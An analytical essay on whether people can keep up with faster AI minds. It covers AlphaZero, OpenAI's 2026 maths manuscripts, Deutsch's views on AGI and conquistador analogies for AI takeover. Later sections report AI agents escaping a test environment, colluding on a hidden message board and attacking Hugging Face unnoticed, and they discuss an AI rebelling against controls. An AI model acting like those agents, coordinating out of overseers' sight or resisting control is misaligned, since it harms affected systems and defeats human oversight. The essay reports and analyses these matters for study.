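Chess experts can learn from a machine that greatly outplays them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's inner workings for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that seemed new compared with human games and that a weaker AI could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved these ideas, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and all four did better when tested on new positions.

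This supports Deutsch's view. The grandmasters had no extra speed or memory, yet they learned some ideas from a mind very unlike their own, from examples, without any verbal explanation.

This support is limited, however. Four players are too few to tell how much of their improvement came from AlphaZero and how much from practice with this sort of puzzle. The researchers also deliberately chose ideas that a student could learn, so the results can't show whether AlphaZero has others that no human could. And a player might learn to recognise the kind of position in which a certain move works without being able to say why, which would fall short of an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

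In 2017, AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than a day. Players soon began to copy ideas from its published games, but the first version of this study didn't appear until 2023, because researchers had to work out how to find such ideas inside a network. The lessons helped the grandmasters keep up with AlphaZero on a few ideas, but didn't bring them anywhere near its strength.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

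Mathematicians faced much more new material in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of one result.

The model produced the results quickly. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. These figures leave out the unsuccessful attempts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published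 the results it considered significant enough. If every problem took three hours, the model spent about 32 hours thinking for each published result.

Human readers began to find mistakes almost immediately. By 7 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. On a small scale, people were correcting a faster thinker's mistakes, as Deutsch described to Harris.

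The rest of the checking has gone more slowly. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version. On 29 November, almost eight weeks after the release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure, though it may have repeated the original count. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about the majority without a Lean version.

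By a rough calculation, people would find it hard to keep up. If a mathematician needs two weeks to check and understand one result, or about 25 results a year, a hundred mathematicians could finish all 372 in under two months. But a single copy of the model, running day and night at 32 hours per result, would produce about 270 results a year, enough to occupy eleven mathematicians full-time. Ten thousand copies, the number of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, would occupy 110,000 mathematicians.

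Two weeks is only a guess and may be optimistic. Few people know enough about any one of these subjects to check a new result, and major results usually take experts months or years to review. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced solutions to three more famous problems on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians might eventually run out of interesting problems to give the model, which would let them catch up. But some suspect that the model had already started to choose its own, because certain questions in the October release were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them.

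### Proofs that people have verified but not understood

A computer can do part of this checking at the machine's pace. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that after the 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes, it took another 17 to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. A person who trusts Lean doesn't have to read the proof. She only has to check that the statement at the top and the definitions it uses match the intended claim. This is a much smaller job, and it grows more slowly than the length of the proof.

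But she learns from it only that the theorem is true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", rather than theorems by themselves. A mathematician who understands a proof can say which idea makes it work, what would go wrong if one of its assumptions were weaker, and where else the same idea might help. Deutsch's claim that people can keep up with AIs is about this kind of understanding, because a theorem without a reason isn't an explanation.

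The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a proof can be verified without being understood. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean version with OpenAI's written paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, a reader who worked through the whole paper would understand an argument that no computer had checked, but not the one in the Lean code. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof.

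Something similar happened with one of the three solutions from 26 October. OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists examined the 1,147-page proof privately for about a month before releasing it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit then complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly checked that the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. He called the manuscript "slop" and saw few new ideas in it. Woit is a hostile critic, and he formed this opinion after a fairly quick look. But he and the committee could both be right, since a proof can be valid and still teach physicists very little.

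A proof can be too long for one person to read. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with help from the company's model Claude, in roughly 250,000 pages. The claim is very new and may turn out to be wrong. Someone who read twenty pages every working day would need fifty years to finish the proof, and could understand it within a career only if a person or machine found a much shorter explanation.

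### Why the manuscripts are hard to read

None of this shows that the ideas in the manuscripts are beyond human understanding. In an article that appears in Portuguese as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the papers. Both complaints were about the writing, and a badly written paper can contain a simple idea.

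The mathematician Henry Cohn had identified the same problem three weeks before the release, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs tend to be messy and poorly motivated, with unnecessary complications. He says human work often goes through such a stage too, but people try not to leave it there. He also says mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, so they have little reason to clean up a machine's proofs. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

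If Cohn is right, better exposition would let people absorb results faster. An AI could help write it, and one that can find a 250,000-page proof might also be able to identify the few ideas that matter in it. OpenAI has said it will improve the presentation of future papers and pay for workshops and conferences on understanding AI results.

But Cohn thinks people can't reach a deep understanding by passively taking in an explanation, whether it comes from a teacher, a book or a personal tutor. They have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set problems. Feynman did this when he interrupted Deutsch's explanation to work out the algorithm himself. A perfect AI tutor could show a student which problems to try and spot her mistakes at once, but she would still have to rebuild the ideas at the speed of her own brain.

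Cohn also notes that even a well-explained discovery takes a whole community great effort to master. His example of what can go wrong is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about how whole numbers add and multiply. Cohn, who hasn't studied the proof, assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Other mathematicians still don't fully understand it, so it has had little influence on their work. Mochizuki thinks at human speed, so an idea can evidently fail to spread even between minds with the same range and speed. If people couldn't understand an AI's discovery, the AI's speed would not have to be the reason.

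### Keeping up and handing over

People who can't absorb a machine's ideas quickly enough could leave that to another machine. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could use the clever new ideas in the 372 results in many ways once they understood them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying too.

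The economist Filipe Campante is more confident that people will stay involved. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, he asks what use knowledge is if humans can't understand it well enough to apply it. He compares mathematicians to trusted newspapers. He and his colleagues asked readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German daily, to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards the readers trusted all news less, including that newspaper, but they visited it more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. As it became harder to judge what was true, a source that could help became more valuable to them.

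The experiment makes it plausible that people will pay for experts who can make sense of AI proofs, but it doesn't show that the experts will be able to do so in time. Campante might not like this answer to his question, but a machine that understood the theorem could use it to build a better scanner, and patients would benefit without any human knowing why it worked.

A chess player who copies an engine's moves will beat the world champion without getting better at chess. She gets better if she studies the moves until she can find similar ones herself. Similarly, someone who relies on a fast assistant has kept up with an idea if she could explain it, find a mistake in it and use it on a new problem without the assistant. If she could do none of these, she has handed the thinking over to the assistant, even if she chose the goal and approved the result.

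Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao and other mathematicians would like to test students in roughly this way, with stronger oral defences in which students have to answer for their work in person. An oral examination can show whether a student understands the thesis she has submitted, though it can't stop her from using an AI to write it.

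Relying on others without following every step can be reasonable when there is good reason to trust their process. Deutsch told Harris that when he sees a doctor or boards a plane, he relies on work he hasn't checked. He assumes that the people involved correct errors in about the way he would if he had the time, background and interest. If he came to think that a profession was bad at correcting its errors, he would choose his doctor more carefully.

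It is more realistic for people to understand how much faster minds check each other, and to tell when the checking has gone wrong, than to understand everything those minds produce. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean makes this fairly easy, because people can study it at leisure and it stays the same however long the proofs become. No such checker exists for medical treatments or economic policies. If AIs both proposed and reviewed policies, and changed their review methods every few hours, people would have to keep up with the reviewers as well.

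## What equal explanatory range implies about danger

People who can't keep up with a faster mind might still take comfort from the idea that its range is the same as theirs. Humans have lived with dangerous humans for a long time. If an AGI could understand nothing that a human couldn't, perhaps it would be no worse. The inference looks like this:

1. An AGI has the same range as a human.
2. How dangerous a mind can be depends on its range.
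3. So an AGI is no more dangerous than a human.

The second premise is false. Explanatory range is about what a mind could eventually understand, while harm depends on what someone does by a particular date. Suppose two burglars can each open any safe, but one needs ten minutes and the other ten years. If a guard walks past every hour, only the faster burglar is a threat.

Deutsch told Harris that it is "racist" to think AIs are more dangerous than humans. Besides equal range, he relies on an argument about morality and on the claim that people will speed up their own thinking with the same technology, although that may happen too late.

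The accusation of racism has some force against people who fear an AGI because of what it is made of, but much less against people who fear its speed. If a woman suddenly began thinking 1,000 times faster than everyone else in her town, her neighbours could reasonably want some safeguards, and they would want them for anyone with the same ability.

### Deutsch's moral argument

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person and would start with our values because it would grow up in our society. Harris asked whether designers might give it some other starting point. Deutsch answered, "We have no culture other than ours."

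Harris had raised Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole world into paper clips. Deutsch replied that this assumes a morality with a foundation that nothing can change, and he thinks no knowledge works like that. People are born with certain desires and fears and immediately begin to revise them. Some become celibate. Others take up parachuting and come to enjoy their inborn fear of heights. In Deutsch's view, people improve their moral ideas by finding and correcting errors, as they do with scientific ones. Any creative mind would also need a morality, because it would have to decide what to do.

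Deutsch argues that if any of our ideas might be wrong, protecting the means of improving them matters more than protecting any one of them. He thinks this principle leads directly to the conclusion that slavery is an abomination. An AGI that accepted the principle would have a reason to leave people free to think and criticise.

Equal explanatory range would also give people a reason not to enslave AGIs. Deutsch argues that an AGI built so that it couldn't choose its own path would be entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would rebel. This is one reason he wants AGIs to have full rights, though he still expects some to be criminals.

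The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody could punish a robot that can copy itself. Deutsch replies that a copy needs hardware to run on, so the original would have to share what it owns. Courts could also fine an AGI, which would reduce its access to physical resources. He says an AGI that makes a backup to escape justice is like a gangster boss who sends minions to commit his crimes and take the blame, and the law already has ways to handle such bosses.

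Deutsch also expects free people to make faster progress than their enemies. He told Harris that a tradition of criticism is the key to rapid progress, and he writes that a mind forced to direct its creativity at a single obsession becomes worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. A fanatical AGI would therefore be less inventive than the free minds around it.

His own account of history gives less reason for confidence. He told Harris that people tried several times to establish a lasting tradition of criticism and that every attempt failed except the European Enlightenment. He also said that most people in the West don't understand what keeps their civilisation stable, and compared them to submarine passengers who think they are in a motorboat and are about to open the hatches for a nicer view. An AGI raised in our culture would be learning from people who mostly lack this understanding.

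In Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks we could do even better with AGIs if we took the problem seriously. But children differ, and AGIs might be copies. Suppose there are 100 million AGIs, each with its own upbringing, and the human rate applies. About one would be dangerous, and the others could help to restrain it. If all 100 million were copies of a single mind, very probably none would be dangerous, but there would be a small chance that all were. The average number of dangerous AGIs is the same in both cases, but if the copies were dangerous, there would be no well-disposed majority to help restrain them.

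Speed would also make it harder to raise an AGI. At k = 1,000, it would live its first eighteen years in less than a week, and its human parents would be asleep for about six of those years. Its builders could run it at human speed until it had grown up, but Deutsch would then have to say whether this was shackling or an ordinary restriction like those parents place on children.

### Intelligence and goals

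According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher David Hume held a similar view, that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want but not what to want. The thesis implies that AGIs' intelligence won't guarantee good goals, but not that their goals will be bad.

Pinker used the same idea, that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, to argue against Deutsch's fear of a slave revolt. On Walker's podcast, he asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Its builders could give it a goal such as inventing new cures without also giving it a desire for freedom.

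Deutsch answered that a creative system can't also be obedient, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will require. Someone in 1900 asking how to produce plenty of electricity in 2000 would not have guessed that uranium was part of the answer. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge would have to be unrestricted, but asked why its goals would have to be unrestricted too. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam, batteries and solar energy, which would require values it could change.

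The uranium example is a good reason not to restrict what a creative machine can think about. But the machine could switch from steam to solar to nuclear power with the same aim of producing cheap electricity. A hostile mind could also change its methods while keeping its aims, so a mind can get better at almost everything without coming to share our aims.

Deutsch is more convincing when he says that goals conflict in ways nobody foresees. For example, the goal of producing cheap electricity doesn't determine how many miners' lives it would be worth. A general mind would need some way to settle such questions, and humans settle them partly by revising what they want. A goal that is both completely fixed and clear in every situation may therefore be harder to build than the paper clip example suggests.

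A mind that can revise its values could revise them away from ours. Deutsch thinks there are moral truths, so a mind that kept correcting its errors might get closer to them. But a mind could understand a moral truth without acting on it. A con man, for example, may know better than his victims how much fraud hurts and still commit it. Deutsch also told Harris that he could imagine situations in which humanity ought to end its own existence, so even an AGI with perfect morality might not always want to preserve us.

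Deutsch suggested that a fast AI's values, like those of our distant descendants, might seem horrible to us without being so. Harris replied that the change would affect people alive now, and that the AI might prefer to use their atoms for something else than to let them live. Nobody lives to see more than a tiny part of a change in values that takes 20,000 years. If the same change took a week, people with the old values would still be alive, and the AI with the new ones might have power over them.

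Speed could also outweigh the disadvantages of fanaticism. Suppose an obsession makes a mind ten times less inventive. At k = 1,000, it would still do the equivalent of 100 years of normal inventive work every year. Deutsch would probably object that a narrow mind eventually reaches a dead end that more time won't get it past, but such a mind could do a great deal of harm before then.

### What Deutsch conceded

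Harris suggested that people could build a paper clip maximiser if they were stupid enough to devote all their resources to it. Deutsch agreed that no fundamental principle rules this out. He said our culture has ways of catching such errors, but they aren't perfect, and similar things have happened many times before.

Harris then distinguished two claims: that people could in principle bridge any gap in understanding between themselves and a superintelligent AI, and that they will avoid building a disastrous one. Deutsch agreed, saying the first is about "what must be so" and the second is about what is available to us "if we play our cards right". He found it plausible that people would keep civilisation stable, and also plausible that they wouldn't. He called the fear of failure very rational, because without it people wouldn't work hard enough to prevent failure.

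Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about danger much less than they appear to. Deutsch doesn't think AI would be safe just because its explanatory range equaled ours, and Bostrom could accept equal range and still be worried. Both think the outcome depends on what people do.

Deutsch and Bostrom still disagree about what to do. Deutsch told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, strict controls could provoke the disaster they were meant to prevent. Bostrom's view implies that giving a fast AGI complete freedom could be a mistake that nobody gets the chance to correct. That risk is a reason to begin with some limits, since it is usually easier to remove a restriction than to take back power. But if the AGI were a person, caution would harm it. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000), a one-year delay in granting its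 rights would seem to it like a thousand years.

Deutsch also said that the bad things we can reasonably imagine happening when people invent AI are the ones we have to watch out for anyway. This is mostly true of the kinds of harm, such as war, fraud and tyranny, but people might have less time to respond.

### Conquest between people with equal range

There are historical cases of conflict between groups whose range was presumably the same but whose knowledge differed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who makes forecasts about AI, discusses three in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*:

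- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took its emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies to conquer it.
- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at a meeting to which he had promised to come in peace, and then ruled through him and a series of puppets. Spanish control was complete by 1572.
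- **Afonso de Albuquerque** helped to plan a Portuguese takeover of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506. By 1513 he had largely succeeded, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though in several battles his enemies had more cannons.

Kokotajlo argues that a small group can conquer a far larger one with technology and cunning that are not overwhelmingly better. He thinks the Spaniards also benefited from experience, since they had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them. An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons to take over.

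A commenter on the essay objected that disease explains the American conquests much better, citing books by Alfred Crosby, Charles Mann and Jared Diamond. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro. It killed the emperor and most of the other leaders, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war. By one estimate, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

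Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew that concession after reading three history books, and he points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted ports rather than empires, so Afonso's case is weaker evidence that a small group could take over a large society. In Mexico, smallpox spread after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses. Cortés had won many victories before the epidemic, but he took the city for good only afterward.

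Cortés also had a great deal of local help. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a talk, Kokotajlo says that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. A commenter on the transcript cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which describes mutually hostile local peoples looking for allies against each other. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. On this view, the conquest of Mexico was partly a local war in which one side had Spanish help. Kokotajlo can accept much of this, because he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies.

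Kokotajlo's emphasis on Spanish cunning may owe something to the surviving sources. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, published in an undergraduate history journal, that the conquerors described their project as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Kokotajlo also chose his third case by looking for another success. Asked at the talk about conquerors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that found little in the Americas and starved, but he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

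The cases therefore show that equal explanatory range gives little protection by itself, though not that a modest lead in knowledge is usually enough for conquest. The Aztecs and Incas could have learned everything the Spaniards knew, and to some extent they did. A few years after Pizarro arrived, the Inca ruler Manco rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital, and he couldn't retake it.

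Japan had more time to learn. Its weapons were far behind those of the Western powers when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Over the next half-century it learned from those powers, without any change in its people's explanatory range, and in 1905 it defeated Russia.

Deutsch could answer that sixteenth-century Spain wasn't an open society, and that his AGIs would grow up among us rather than arrive from abroad. Both points are fair, and the conquests don't directly test his moral argument. But a shared culture didn't keep the Spaniards at peace with each other. Cortés defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war. Political freedom at home doesn't always protect outsiders either. Britain and France had elected parliaments and fairly free newspapers when they conquered much of Africa. Deutsch's proposal to make AGIs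 full members of society might prevent such treatment, but only if the more powerful members continued to respect the others' rights. According to the AI Impacts essay, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies.

### How quickly institutions can react

Societies mostly control dangerous people through institutions such as police forces, courts and parliaments. These take days, months or years to decide, which is usually fast enough because criminals and foreign armies also act at human speed.

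Deutsch's proposal to fine a criminal AGI depends on this as well. A six-month trial would give a defendant with k = 1,000 the equivalent of 500 years to hide its resources or prepare an escape. The court could freeze its assets and computing power on the first day, but someone would have to detect the crime first.

An incident in July 2026 showed how long detection can take. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In September, an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging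 Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event of that date, but other researchers thought the activity went beyond what it had described.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents probe Hugging Face, with no evidence that they broke in |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
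| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| September | A researcher identifies the wider activity in May |

The company that ran the agents therefore took about a week after the peak to discover what they had done. If 700 agents had worked nonstop from 11 to 13 July, they would have done about 50,000 hours of work, or 25 human working years. The real total was lower because the agents joined gradually.

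The delay happened because OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers, not because the agents thought too fast for anyone to follow. Human hackers can also go unnoticed for weeks. The incident is therefore evidence about how slowly organisations notice trouble, not about what a mind with a large k could do. But a faster intruder can do more damage during a week's delay.

Institutions can react faster by making some decisions in advance. Stock exchanges, for example, stop trading automatically when prices fall by more than a set amount. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. An automatic rule could be faster still. But people can only write such rules for kinds of trouble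 they have thought of, and a creative opponent would look for others.

### Defenders, infrastructure and rivals

A fast attacker might face fast defenders. If both sides had systems with the same k, neither would have a speed advantage. Hugging Face says that an AI system helped to detect the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, doing "in hours what would usually take days".

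The company first sought this help from leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used a freely available model on its own computers. Defenders therefore need to have a suitable system ready before an attack.

People also need to be able to trust the AI that defends them. If an attacking AI and a defending AI came from the same developer, they might have similar aims and cooperate. The agents on the unauthorised message board exchanged about 70,000 messages, so systems that people run separately don't necessarily stay separate. Faster thinking also helps defence more in some areas than in others. A defender can repair software as soon as it finds the fault, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

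AIs also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and many of the physical delays that slow research would slow a takeover too. Deutsch told Pinker that the "runaway" part of such scenarios is one of the least plausible, because an AI would need experiments to improve its own hardware.

Pinker argued that people also provide protection during development, because the more sophisticated a system is, the more people it takes to build and the more it falls under the ordinary constraints on companies and other institutions. He thinks a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments. But Walker had asked about the least careful developers, and about a race in which cutting corners on safety brings AGI sooner. A large company could take part in such a race, so Pinker's answer gives less reason to rule out a careless company than a lone teenager.

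An AI could gain control over people even while depending on them. Cortés depended on Mexicans for most of his soldiers, and he ruled the Aztec capital for a time through its own emperor. The AI Impacts essay describes a similar route for AI, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats one without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. An AI that needed people to run power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but less reason to let them make decisions.

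Finally, there may be many AIs with different aims. Hanson's doubts about a single project matching the rest of the world suggest that no system could act unopposed. Competition could then protect people, since each system would have a reason to expose or resist the others.

The conquistadors were also rivals, but this did little for the people they conquered. The Spanish commanders disagreed about which of them should rule Mexico, and none was fighting for Aztec independence. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could take over even while competing fiercely. Having many rival AIs wouldn't be enough to protect people if none of the AIs wanted them to stay free. People would be better protected if some powerful AIs did want this, as Deutsch hopes AGIs raised in an open society would.

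### Systems that are not universal explainers

Something can be extremely dangerous to people who are able to understand it, even if it can't understand them. Smallpox is a virus, so its explanatory range is zero, yet it killed far more people in the conquest of the Americas than the Spaniards did. Humans eventually worked out how to beat it. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and the disease had been eradicated by 1980, but that was centuries too late for the Aztecs.

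The same could be true of a fast AI that isn't a universal explainer, and so is outside Deutsch's claim of equal range. He told Pinker that he saw no sign of an AGI and expected people to be talking about lesser AIs for a very long time. His moral argument doesn't cover such systems either, because he doesn't regard them as people who could join a society or improve their morality by criticism.

Deutsch's objection to shackles does not apply to present-day AI. He writes that directing such an AI even more narrowly towards a fixed goal would do it no harm. He and Bostrom could therefore agree to keep such systems under strict control, if they could agree on which systems they were. Deutsch thinks we would recognise an AGI when we saw one, but he distrusts formal tests, so people could enslave a person they mistook for a tool, or free a dangerous tool they mistook for a person.

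Deutsch and Pinker see the safety of these lesser systems as an ordinary engineering problem. Deutsch's example is driverless cars. The public decides how safe they must be, perhaps ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, and engineers meet that standard. He adds that no technology is completely safe, and that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration.

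This approach works well when accidents are small and easy to notice, and when people have time to fix the cause before many more occur. A locomotive accident is obvious at once and happens in one place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also lesser systems on Deutsch's view, but hundreds of them were involved before the company that ran them knew about the attack.

Explainers have an advantage over systems that can't explain. If Deutsch is right, a system with a fixed set of ideas will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, and people can look for a response outside that set. No human can beat the best chess engine at chess, but anyone with access to the computer can switch it off. This advantage only helps if people notice the danger and think of a response in time to act on it. A system that could only search software for familiar kinds of weakness might find and exploit thousands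 of them before anyone worked out a general remedy.
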